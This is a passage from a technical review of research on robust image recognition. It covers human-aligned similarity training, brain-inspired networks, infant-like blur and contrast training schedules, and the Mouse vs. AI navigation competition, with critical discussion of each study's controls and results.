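1. They took the image network of SigLIP, a large vision-language model, and learned a linear adjustment of its output, so that its choices matched people's answers and were uncertain where people were uncertain. The adjusted teacher agreed with 61.7% of new human choices. Since people disagree among themselves, the highest possible figure was about 66.7%.
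2. They used the teacher to sort the ImageNet training pictures into broad groups, then drew any number of new triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
3. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each of the three pairs is the most alike. Other models then trained to give the same probabilities.

As Muttenthaler and colleagues define it, the loss for one triplet is

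L = KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²,

where KL is the same measure of distance between lists of probabilities that AugMix uses. The last term keeps the model's weights θ close to their original values θ*, so that it does not forget what it already knew. Take a dog, a fish and a chair, again with invented numbers. If the teacher gives 0.7 to dog and fish, 0.2 to dog and chair, and 0.1 to fish and chair, while the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the KL term is about 0.18. Training lowers it by moving the two animals closer together.

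The researchers applied this to several kinds of model, including ordinary classifiers, SigLIP, a captioning model called CapPa, and DINOv2. Before training, the models agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of new triplets with broadly different objects. After training, they agreed on 66% to 69%, more often than a typical person did (62%).

To test robustness, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, improved for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It also improved on all four BREEDS tests, which train and test a classifier on different members of the same category, such as different breeds of dog. When the classifier had only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. These gains are useful, but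 they were measured on natural photographs and don't show whether the models handle noise, blur or fog better.

The gains on BREEDS are partly expected, given the training. The BREEDS pictures and the triplets both came from ImageNet, so the models had probably already learned to group the test breeds with the training breeds. The gains on ImageNet-A are more surprising because its photographs come from elsewhere.

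It is harder to say how much of either gain comes from the human data. The main comparisons are between each model and its earlier version, but the later version had also learned from a strong teacher network. That alone can improve robustness, since Proteus acquired DINOv2's robustness by imitating it, without human judgements. Isolating the effect of the human data therefore requires a comparison with a student of the same SigLIP network without the human adjustment. Muttenthaler and colleagues do show that the human data changed what the models learned. When an aligned model and an unaligned baseline disagreed about similarity, every participant in a follow-up study sided more often with the aligned model. This is good evidence that the aligned models judge similarity more as people do, which may or may not explain why they are more accurate on difficult photographs.

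### Does being brain-like make a network robust?

Robust networks often resemble the brain more closely. Brain-like activity might make a network robust, robust training might make it brain-like, or a simpler property, such as smoother features, might produce both.

Comparing existing networks cannot show whether similarity to the brain makes a network more robust, and even the correlation is inconsistent. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 ImageNet-trained models with human brain scans. Models with greater effective robustness to texture changes were consistently more similar to early visual areas. For higher areas, similarity correlated with robustness only when participants had viewed synthetic pictures, not natural ones.

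The training experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the network's brain-likeness and then measured robustness. When real responses help and shuffled ones do not, as in the monkey and Illinois studies, something in the match between pictures and brain activity must be responsible for the gain. The data do not support a stronger conclusion, because a robust artificial teacher transferred its robustness in the same way.

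Brains may be only one of several sources of robust responses. EVNet's ablations also showed that overall resemblance to the brain is an unreliable guide to robustness.

There is less evidence for the reverse, that training networks to resist attacks makes them more like brains or people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. The training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks but no more similar to the brain. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states a similar conclusion about how networks sort objects into categories. However, strong adversarial training made a ResNet-50's errors slightly more consistent with people's in the 2021 Tübingen comparison, so the effect may depend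 on what researchers measure.

The most serious rival explanation for the networks' resistance is that they are smoother, meaning that small changes to a picture cause only small changes in their output. The Illinois networks did become smoother as well as more resistant. To test whether smoothness was enough, Shao and colleagues trained other networks with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. At equal smoothness, the brain-trained networks still coped better with attacks designed for a different network. Smoothness alone therefore does not explain their resistance, and the 2026 experiments found that coarse patterns do not explain it either.

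Less reliance on fine detail could still explain the gains on common corruptions. A network that relies less on fine detail should improve on noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression but gain little in fog, which weakens coarse and fine patterns alike. The monkey-trained network improved on the same families of corruption and not on weather. Safarani and colleagues found that a change in frequency preferences explained only part of what their network picked out of noisy pictures. But they did not train a network to have those preferences and measure its accuracy on the 14 corruptions.

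That experiment would need three copies of one network: one trained on V1 responses, one trained on the responses of an artificial network given only blurred pictures, and one trained with ordinary noise augmentation. It should also use full-sized photographs, because the pictures in the mouse and monkey studies were at most 64 pixels wide. The Mouse vs. AI competition, which has a separate track for alignment with mouse brain activity, addresses the same question with moving animals instead of still photographs.

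## Training that imitates the development of infant sight

Newborn babies see poorly, whereas a network usually trains on sharp colour photographs from the start. Some researchers suspect that this difference helps explain why people cope so well with poor images. They have trained ordinary networks on degraded pictures, sometimes improving the picture quality during training to imitate how a child's sight develops. The method needs no brain recordings or new architecture. It makes networks more robust to noise, blur and several other corruptions, but there is much less evidence that the order of the pictures matters.

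### Why poor early sight might help

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, put a newborn's acuity below 20/600, meaning that the baby sees less detail at 20 feet than an adult with normal sight sees at 600. Acuity rises to the adult level over the first few years. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this slow start is useful because, while fine detail is missing, the visual system has to combine information over large areas to recognise anything, and it may keep doing so once sight sharpens. They found a similar effect in face-recognition networks, which drew on larger areas of the image and recognised faces better when the pictures were blurred early in training.

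The main evidence from people comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites two findings. Children who could see fairly sharply as soon as they gained sight after surgery could tell faces apart by single features, but failed to notice changes in how the features were arranged. Children whose colour receptors had already matured when they began to see were much worse at recognising grey pictures than coloured ones. The developmental explanation is that the first group missed the blurred stage of early sight and the second missed the stage with little colour.

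But these children also had hardly any useful sight before surgery, and that deprivation could have caused both problems. Covering a kitten's eye during a critical period in its development does lasting harm to its sight. Achille and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks have a critical period too, because blurred pictures at the start of training permanently lowered their accuracy. Experiments with networks can help to settle the question, since researchers can change the pictures and keep everything else the same.

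Other studies of children suggest that robustness depends partly on experience. Between the ages of three and five, children become much better at recognising objects in noise, and adults are better still. Children seem to rely on outlines from an early age. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, young children recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures, and better than blurred pictures.

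### Learning from noisy and blurred pictures

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, tested whether training on noisy images makes a network behave more like a person. They used Gaussian noise and phase-scrambled noise, which forms cloudy patches because neighbouring pixels change together. They measured the share of signal in each picture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean photograph. Each observer's threshold was the share of signal at which they were right half the time, so a lower threshold means better recognition.

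For 20 people, the average threshold was 0.255 with Gaussian noise and 0.315 with patchy noise. For eight standard CNNs, it was 0.535 and 0.446. The networks needed far more signal than people did and, unlike people, needed more with Gaussian noise than with patchy noise. Their difficulty with Gaussian noise is surprising, because averaging over neighbouring pixels removes much of it. The networks had evidently not learned to do this averaging.

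The researchers then trained a VGG-19 further on clean pictures and on pictures with both kinds of noise. The clean pictures were necessary because networks trained only on heavy noise became worse at recognising clean ones. The resulting network had lower thresholds than all 20 people for both kinds of noise and, like them, did worse with the patchy kind.

The network could beat people without recognising objects as they do, so Jang and colleagues also compared thresholds picture by picture. Another 20 people watched 800 photographs emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and stopped each one when they recognised the object. The noise-trained network's thresholds had a correlation of 0.53 with people's, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures. The correlation between the averages of two halves of the human group was 0.94, so the noise-trained network's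 thresholds still didn't reflect much of what makes a picture hard for people. The noise-trained network's activity also matched activity in the visual cortex better than the standard network's did, in brain scans of people viewing 16 objects with and without noise.

Noise training hardly changed the first layer. The difference in robustness appeared at about the fourth layer and grew in later ones. VOneNet and EVNet put their brain-inspired parts at the front, where this training changed the network least.

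The benefits carried over to some other distortions. Training on one of the two noises did not help with the other, but training on Gaussian noise did help with salt-and-pepper noise. In a small test that used real weather, a version trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes also beat the standard network on 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather and matched it on 102 clear ones.

Blur is a more natural candidate for what people learn from, because adults see it constantly. Only the centre of the retina provides fine detail, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus look blurred. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight CNN designs in three ways: on clear pictures, on mostly clear pictures with some blur, and on equal numbers of pictures at five levels of blur (standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels).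 The networks saw all levels in random order, so this was ordinary data augmentation, although the reason for using blur was biological.

Networks trained with strong blur predicted activity in monkey V1 and V2 better than standard networks did, even though the monkeys had seen only clear pictures. The two kinds of network predicted activity in V4 and IT equally well. Strong blur also raised the networks' shape bias considerably, though not to the human level, while weak blur raised it only slightly. Training with strong blur improved accuracy on most of the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including kinds of noise not used in training. Some of that improvement was predictable, since Gaussian blur is one of the 19 and resembles several others.

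*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026), a conference poster from the same laboratory, compares these methods directly. Parde and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on blur, noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain, and compared them with people on 800 pictures. Blur training helped with both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and modestly with blur, and it produced the closest match to human thresholds. Weather training helped least. Networks trained on mild noise did about as badly as those trained on weather, so Parde and colleagues suggest that the severity of the degradation determines the benefit. This is plausible, but the tests used only blurred and noisy images, which put the weather-trained networks at a disadvantage.

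### How the developmental visual diet works

Unlike these networks, those in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) were trained on poor pictures first and good ones later. The researchers collected measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25, fitted a smooth curve to each, and used the curves to degrade the training pictures. The degradation fades as the simulated age t rises during training.

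For acuity, the program blurs the picture with a standard deviation of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x),

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is the acuity written as a fraction. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a newborn's acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, 20/60 gives 0.9, and adult acuity of 20/20 gives 0.3.

To imitate the development of colour vision, the program mixes the photograph with a grey copy of itself. Each pixel becomes S times its colour value plus (1 − S) times its grey value, where S is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adults.

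The treatment of contrast is less familiar. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine, and a Fourier transform calculates the power of each. The program deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold,

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

and rebuilds the picture from the rest. P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is in months. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how fast it falls later on.

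Take a simulated child of 24 months, with β = 0.0001 and λ = 150, the settings of one of the main networks. Suppose, for illustration, that contrast sensitivity has reached 0.4 at this age. The calculation is as follows:

1. t/λ is 24/150, or 0.16. This is less than 1, so the denominator is 1.
2. The threshold is P × 0.0001 × 0.6, or 0.00006P.
3. A coarse pattern that carries much of a banana's outline, with a power of 0.001P, stays in the picture. A faint pattern in the texture of the skin, with a power of 0.00002P, disappears.

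At birth, when C is 0, the threshold would be 0.0001P. In an adult, C is 1 and the threshold is zero, so this step removes nothing from the picture. Blur weakens fine patterns regardless of their strength, while this step removes any faint pattern, including coarse ones. The two steps overlap because fine patterns in photographs also tend to be fainter.

Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small set of pictures and chose three: DVD-S for its reliance on shape, DVD-P for its accuracy, and DVD-B as a compromise. The simulated child ages by one month per pass through the training pictures in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P. Training lasts 300 passes, so the child reaches the age of 25 only at the end in DVD-S, but after 75 passes in DVD-P. The researchers then used these settings for other datasets and architectures without further tuning, which makes the results more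 convincing.

### Shape bias and hidden shapes

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 63.0 |
| DVD-P | 0.70 | 65.0 |
| DVD-B | 0.83 | 58.7 |
| DVD-S | 0.90 | shown only on a graph |

Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96, and children aged four to six about 0.88. DVD-P is the most impressive of the three because it doubled the network's shape bias and made it two points more accurate on clean pictures. Raising shape bias further reduced clean accuracy, by about four points with DVD-B. Shape bias also rose with ImageNet photographs, with two methods that use no labels, and in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

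DVD-B already had a strong shape bias at a simulated age of about 20 months, and Lu and colleagues point out that infants also show one by the age of two. This agreement is weak evidence that the network develops as a child does, because the researchers chose how many months each training pass represents. With a different choice, the same stage of training would have corresponded to a different age.

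IllusionBench tests the use of shape differently, with 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as clouds or market stalls, together form one of 16 shapes. A network may name the hidden shape or the scene.

| Model | Names the shape (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50, stylised pictures | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 15.5 |
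| DVD-P | 16.4 |
| ViT-L | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |
| DVD-S | 36.2 |

Training on stylised pictures produces a high shape-bias score, yet the network trained this way found few of the hidden shapes. DVD-S found two and a half times as many, so its reliance on shape extends beyond the cue-conflict pictures. It still missed almost two-thirds of the hidden shapes, and DVD-P did no better than an ordinary large transformer.

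The comparison with the multimodal models is less fair. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked these models to look for the shape, but in the instruction they publish, they ask only for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that detected both a forest and a hidden guitar could reasonably have chosen a label for something in the forest. The models tested are also several generations old.

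### Corrupted pictures and the missing comparisons

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 corruptions at five levels of severity. At high severity, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate under pixelation, JPEG compression and similar damage. The ordinary network was not an artificially weak baseline, because it had also trained with common augmentations, including some blur, greyscale and brightness changes.

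These ratios are hard to compare with other results. Doubling an accuracy of 10% is a much smaller gain than doubling one of 35%, and the researchers give the accuracies themselves only in graphs. Their corruptions also differ from the standard fifteen. The weather group includes rain, drizzle, snow and an icy window, but not fog, which VOneNet handled badly. The researchers did not test changes in brightness or contrast either. The gains in rain and snow are still encouraging, because VOneNet, EVNet and training on monkey V1 brought no benefit in bad weather.

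The researchers also trained networks on every combination of the three changes. The contrast threshold had the largest effect on shape bias, which was 0.73 with contrast alone, 0.41 with blur alone, 0.44 with blur and colour together, and 0.85 with all three. Contrast also helped most on corrupted images. Blur and colour helped mainly with motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression, and hardly at all with noise or weather. The researchers trained only one network per combination, so small differences may be due to chance, but the advantage of contrast is large.

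This finding somewhat weakens the original hypothesis, which was about poor acuity. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that deleting weak wave patterns only roughly imitates the slow development of contrast sensitivity in children. They got similar results with gentler and more realistic versions of the step, so the exact formula doesn't seem to matter. JPEG compression also discards weak patterns to save space, so some of the gain on compressed pictures may come from training on similar damage. Mintun and colleagues raised the same objection to data augmentation.

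To test whether the order matters, Lu and colleagues kept the same levels of blur, contrast and colour but shuffled them in time. On average over three training runs, the network trained in the natural order gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the shuffled one, so the natural order helps with shape bias. The researchers report this control only for shape bias, not for corrupted pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper found that shape bias predicts robustness to corruptions poorly, so the shape result doesn't show that the order also improves robustness. The diet may make networks robust simply because they have seen many degraded pictures, in whatever order.

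Even for shape, the shuffled network differs in a second way, because it still receives heavily degraded pictures near the end of training, while the other network finishes on clear ones like those in the test. Training a network on the degraded pictures in random order, and then on clear ones, would separate the benefit of starting with poor sight from that of ending with good sight.

The study also doesn't compare the diet with AugMix or PRIME. The strongest method it does compare is adversarial training, which DVD-B matched or beat on most corruptions other than JPEG compression, with less than a quarter of the computing time. But adversarial training is a weak baseline here, since Rusak and colleagues found that it can lower accuracy on ImageNet-C. The published results don't show whether the diet does better than AugMix or PRIME, or whether combining it with either would improve on that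 method alone. Lu and colleagues (2026) presented the work at a vision science meeting in May 2026, but their abstract reported no new experiments.

### Does the order help with corruptions?

Raj and colleagues compared their own sequence of blur levels with plain blur augmentation. For the small images of CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 for 13 passes on heavily blurred images, 27 on moderately blurred ones, and then 160 on mostly clear ones. The later stages still included some images at the earlier blur levels to keep the network from forgetting them.

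| Training (ResNet-18) | Clean error (%) | Error on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| Blur on a random 20% of pictures | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Blurred to sharp | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| Sharp to blurred | 15.0 | 36.0 |

The ordered training lowered the error on corrupted pictures by 7.0 points and random blur lowered it by 6.6, so the order can account for at most 0.4 points. Even that difference may have another cause, because the network trained in order saw more blur. Blurred pictures made up all of its first 40 passes and a fifth of the remaining 160, which is 36% of the total, compared with 20% for random blur. The reversed order did badly, but that network spent most of its training on heavy blur and then had to classify sharper pictures.

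Unlike Achille and colleagues, Raj and colleagues conclude that early blur is not harmful in itself. The results from Raj and colleagues partly support both views. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50's error on corrupted pictures fell from 51.9% to 49.0%, but its error on clean pictures rose from 11.0% to 16.0%. The method combines well with some kinds of augmentation. Adding it to RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations, lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 18.8% to 14.6%.

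Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, also found little benefit in training on blurred images before sharp ones. A network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp images performed best across different levels of blur and was the most human-like. Unlike Jang and Tong, they found blur training improved the recognition of overall shape slightly or not at all.

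The strongest case for the order comes from Cai and colleagues, who trained networks without labels and tested them on corrupted pictures. The networks learned from videos that circle around single objects. The training method, CATDiet, increases colour from nearly grey to full, reduces blur in five stages, and teaches the network to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames, as an infant might learn from watching an object turn. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's output and tested it with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

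A ResNet trained with full colour throughout had an mCE of 90.8. With the colour schedule alone, the mCE was 84.8 in the natural order, 87.3 when shuffled and 94.1 in reverse. Training on the shuffled pictures therefore gave more than half of the six-point improvement, and the natural order added the rest. All three parts together lowered the mCE to 72.0, and the natural order again did better than the shuffled one.

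CombDiet, a more practical version, uses the diet for the first 30% of training and standard augmentation for the rest. Both the ordered and the shuffled network finish on the standard pictures, which removes one weakness of the control that Lu and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues trained four networks on video from a camera worn by one child from 6 to 32 months of age, using two methods that need no labels, SimCLR and DINO (the forerunner of DINOv2). The table shows the mCE on corrupted pictures from 15 ImageNet classes.

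| Network | Natural order | Shuffled | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 71.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| DINO, ViT | 70.3 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| DINO, ResNet | 66.7 | 89.6 | 77.4 |

The natural order beat the shuffled order every time, and it beat standard training in three of four cases. These effects of order are larger than those Raj and colleagues found. Order may matter more when a network learns without labels, but both comparisons have problems.

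The standard networks did not learn from neighbouring frames, so that learning, rather than early blur or greyness, may explain CombDiet's lead over them. The shuffled networks are a doubtful control because shuffling sometimes damaged learning in general. In another experiment with 50 object categories, the shuffled DINO transformer classified only 17% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 80% for each of the other two. Its poor results on corrupted pictures are therefore weak evidence about robustness. Cai and colleagues also describe the second phase of the shuffled version as standard training, without mentioning the learning from neighbouring frames that CombDiet keeps. If the shuffled networks lacked it, they differed from CombDiet in more than order.

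CombDiet did not help on every test. With ten object categories, the SimCLR transformer had an mCE of 68.0, compared with 67.8 after standard training. On black silhouettes from three categories, the SimCLR ResNet scored 41%, well below the standard network's 54%, although the researchers say the diet strengthens reliance on shape. This study too leaves out AugMix and PRIME, but it includes two other methods that change their augmentations during training, and CombDiet clearly beat both.

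Cai and colleagues (2026) published this version of the study at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. They designed CombDiet for smooth video of one large object near the centre of the frame, and they leave open how well it would work in the cluttered, unpredictable scenes that a moving infant or animal sees.

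## Mouse vs. AI: animals and artificial agents on one task

The Mouse vs. AI competition, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, tested vision during movement. Mice and artificial agents (programs that choose their own actions) look for the same object in the same virtual landscape, in clear conditions and with visual disturbances such as fog. The organisers report that mice cope better than their baseline agents. A very simple network later won the robustness track with a score of 95.4%, but the organisers' paper doesn't give the mice's success rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the winner matched the mice.

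The task is navigation, not classification. An agent has only one object to find. It sees many frames per trial, and the object looks larger as the agent approaches, so a single bad frame matters little. A network that does well here might do badly on ImageNet-C, where it gets one picture and has to choose among 1,000 labels. But both tests measure whether a visual system still works under a disturbance that was absent from its training.

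### One landscape for mice and agents

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) tests mice and artificial agents in a virtual landscape with trees, shrubs, moving grass and shadows, built in the video game engine Unity. In each trial, a grey object appears up to 30 degrees to the left or right, and the mouse or agent has five seconds to reach it. The object is about as bright as its surroundings, so it doesn't stand out. It appears close by at first, then further away in later trials as the mouse or agent succeeds more often.

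A mouse runs on a styrofoam ball floating on air, with its head held still and three screens around it. Turning the ball moves the mouse through the landscape on the screens, and reaching the object earns it a few drops of water. An agent receives a greyscale picture of 86 × 155 pixels and responds with three numbers, for moving forwards or backwards, moving sideways and turning. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights to earn more reward. The agent gets 20 points for reaching the object and loses one point for every step before that.

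The organisers calculate that the agents' images have about 2.4 times finer resolution than mouse vision. At the full distance, the object is 5.5 degrees wide, or about 14 pixels in the agents' images.

Competitors could train their agents in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers kept three other disturbances secret and used them only in testing.

### How well do the mice do?

Fourteen mice took an average of about 13 sessions to become experts, which meant reaching the object in 70% of trials at the full distance. The animal baseline comes from three expert mice over six sessions of about 210 trials each. Schneider and colleagues write that they provide the mice's average success rate in each condition, but the figures are not in the paper. They report only that mice kept high success rates in difficult conditions, while baseline agents often failed.

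An earlier pilot study, *Uncovering behavioral strategies* (Schneider, 2025), reported a similar result, also without giving numbers. It compared mice with agents that used a two-layer CNN. Both learned the task within a few hundred trials, moved and turned at similar speeds, and developed a preference for one direction. The mice did significantly better under most disturbances.

A fair comparison needs the mice's success rate in clear conditions as well as under each disturbance, because a mouse can fail for reasons unrelated to sight, such as no longer being thirsty. In a made-up example, fog lowers a mouse's success rate from 80% to 75% and an agent's from 97% to 90%. The agent succeeds more often in both conditions, but its rate drops by seven percentage points and the mouse's by only five.

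The mice and agents also trained differently. According to the Mouse vs. AI training guide, the mice trained only in clear conditions, so fog was new to them but not to agents that had trained in it. But animals can keep learning during a test, while Mouse vs. AI's *Submission Guide* forbids training agents during evaluation.

Some of the mice's robustness may come from how they move. EPFL's *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* describes an experiment in which mice judged shapes that were partly hidden, at five levels. The less of a shape was visible, the closer the mice went to the screen before choosing. They did this the first time they saw partly hidden shapes, and the mice that went closer tended to choose correctly more often under the hardest conditions. A classifier that receives a single fixed picture cannot do this, but an agent in the competition could learn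 to use its movements in a similar way.

### A score that punishes the worst failure

The robustness score combines an agent's average success rate (ASR) over all five conditions with its minimum success rate (MSR), which is its result in the worst condition:

score = (ASR + MSR) / 2.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of trials in clear conditions, 90% in fog, and 85%, 80% and 50% under the three secret disturbances. Its ASR is 80% and its MSR is 50%, so it scores 65%. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials in every condition scores 75%, despite its lower average. This scoring method is stricter than the mean corruption error, in which good results on some corruptions can offset a very poor result on another.

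### Why a two-layer network won

A team from the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City won both tracks. In their report, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, compare the winning network with several others that they tried:

| Network | Average over conditions (%) | Worst condition (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer CNN | 94.2 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| Two-layer CNN with gating | 95.6 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
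| Two-layer CNN with gating and normalisation | 96.8 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Two-layer CNN with memory of earlier frames | 92.8 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| 4-layer residual network | 91.4 | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| 4-layer residual network with augmentation | 72.6 | 47.0 | 59.8 |
| 24-layer residual network | 81.0 | 51.0 | 66.0 |

The column headings follow the organisers' definitions. Pham and colleagues instead describe the first figure as success in standard conditions and the second as success under disturbances. The final score is the same either way, but the numbers fit the organisers' definitions better. Every worst-condition result is a whole number, as expected from 100 trials in one condition. None of the averages is a whole number, but most are multiples of 0.2, as expected from five conditions with 100 trials each.

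How to interpret the 24-layer network's failure depends on the definition used. Pham and colleagues take the 30-point difference between its two figures as evidence that it memorised the training scenes and failed on unfamiliar ones. But if the first figure is an average over five conditions, the network succeeded in about 88% of trials in the other four. It would then have one severe weakness, and the table doesn't show which disturbance caused it.

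Pham and colleagues offer two main reasons for the small network's success. It has too little capacity to memorise particular scenes, and finding one simple object doesn't require the many layers that help a network tell 1,000 classes apart. They also found deep networks less stable to train by reinforcement learning. The second main reason seems especially plausible, and it would mean that small networks have an advantage only on tasks like this one, whereas larger networks usually do better on ImageNet-C.

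The winning network has two additions, gating and normalisation. The gating multiplies each feature by a learned value between 0 and 1, so the network can suppress unreliable features. Gating raised the score by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the worst-condition result. Adding normalisation raised the score by a further 3.6 points. The ablation table gives identical results for removing the gating and for removing both parts, so Pham and colleagues never tested normalisation without gating.

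They suggest that normalisation helps because it cancels changes in overall brightness. Their formula makes this doubtful. It turns each pixel value x into

(x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are running averages collected during training. Suppose μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.5, but if the light is halved, the pixel is 0.3 and becomes −1. EVNet's light adaptation would cancel this change because it uses each picture's own mean. The winning network applies the same μ and σ to every picture once training has ended, so normalisation may have helped mainly by making training easier.

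Chance could also explain part of the improvement. With 100 trials, the standard error is about 2.4 points for a success rate of 94% and about 3.2 points for 88%, so the six-point rise in the worst condition is not conclusive. The 24-layer network's 51% is too low for chance in the test trials to explain, though another training run might have produced a better result.

### The failure of augmentation and memory

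Data augmentation caused the largest drop, lowering the 4-layer network's score from 87.7% to 59.8%. The team had altered the network's training pictures with rain, fog, darkness, changes in brightness and contrast, and random masking. This seems to contradict the ImageNet results, where AugMix and PRIME greatly improved accuracy on corrupted pictures.

But the augmented agent did worse almost everywhere. By the organisers' definition, its average success in the four conditions other than its worst was 79%, compared with about 93% for the same network without augmentation. Heavy alterations make it harder for an agent in training to discover which actions earn rewards, so it had probably not learned the basic task as well. Pham and colleagues blame a careless choice of alterations that didn't resemble the test conditions. They tried only one set of alterations on one network and don't report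 adding it to the winning CNN, so the result counts against that set of alterations but doesn't show that augmentation harms navigation in general.

Memory of earlier frames did not help either. When the team added an LSTM, a recurrent component that carries information from one frame to the next, the score fell from 91.6% to 89.9%. Training the LSTM from scratch was unstable. Predify uses recurrence differently, as feedback between layers.

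### Predicting activity in the mouse's brain

In the alignment track, the organisers measured how well an agent's internal activity predicts the brain activity of a mouse doing the same task. Competitors could not train their networks on brain recordings, unlike the researchers who trained classifiers on recordings from mouse V1. To win, an agent also had to succeed in more than half of its trials at the full distance, which ruled out networks that could not do the task.

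The organisers recorded neurons in V1 and higher visual areas with a microscope while mice searched for the object. The hidden test set covers about 178 minutes and more than 50,000 neurons. The scoring works as follows:

1. The organisers play the video that the mouse saw to the trained network, whose weights stay fixed.
2. For each layer, they compress the activity into a smaller set of values that captures most of its variation.
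3. They fit a weighted sum of these values to each neuron's activity.
4. They calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity and average it over all neurons. The best layer gives the network's score.

Pham and colleagues won this track with a much deeper network. It has 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million weights, compared with 1.4 million for the small CNN. Its best version scored 0.1517, and a small CNN scored 0.1451.

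Both scores are low. A correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of a neuron's variation, though much of the rest may be unpredictable from the picture, because neurons are noisy and a mouse's movements also affect its visual cortex. The organisers define this score as a correlation. The team's report differs here too, describing it as the share of variation explained, which would make 0.15 a much better result.

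### Do robustness and likeness to the brain come apart?

Pham and colleagues conclude from their two wins that a simple network helps robustness, while matching the brain requires a large one. If they are right, making a network more like the brain could be the wrong way to make it robust. But the differences between their networks are too small and too confounded to support such a general conclusion.

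The best deep network beat the small CNN by only 0.0066 in alignment. Nine versions of the deep network, which differed mainly in how long they had trained, scored from 0.1467 to 0.1517. The weakest beat the small CNN by 0.0016, less than a third of the spread among the deep versions. Training time had no clear effect. The best version had trained for 1.14 million steps, but one with 80,000 steps scored 0.1495 and one with 520,000 scored 0.1470. Testing both networks before training would be a useful control, because a large untrained network might already predict some neural activity.

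The deep networks were also fairly robust. Pham and colleagues report robustness scores of 89% to 91% for most of them, close to the plain two-layer CNN's 91.6% and far above the 24-layer residual network's 66.0%. Depth alone therefore doesn't prevent robustness in this task. The small CNN in the alignment comparison trained for about 500,000 steps and the robustness winner for 1.75 million, so they were different trained networks. The deep and small networks differed in learning rate and number of weights as well as depth.

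To show how robustness and alignment are related in general, researchers would need both scores for many networks, ideally from different teams. Comparing two networks, however well, could not show this. The Mouse vs. AI workshop programme lists talks by three other teams, from Paris, Kharagpur and McGill University in Montreal, and one by the organisers on the winners and their models. The organisers also planned a summary paper, for which leading teams had to supply their training code. Researchers could use that code to retrain each network several times and separate the effect of its design from luck.

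The most relevant entry for brain-inspired design would be one of the organisers' baselines, a CNN modelled on the mouse visual system. This model had predicted mouse neural activity well in earlier work. Schneider and colleagues trained it in the same way as an ordinary CNN and a ResNet-18, so comparing the three would be a fairly direct test of whether the design helps, but their paper gives no scores for any of them.
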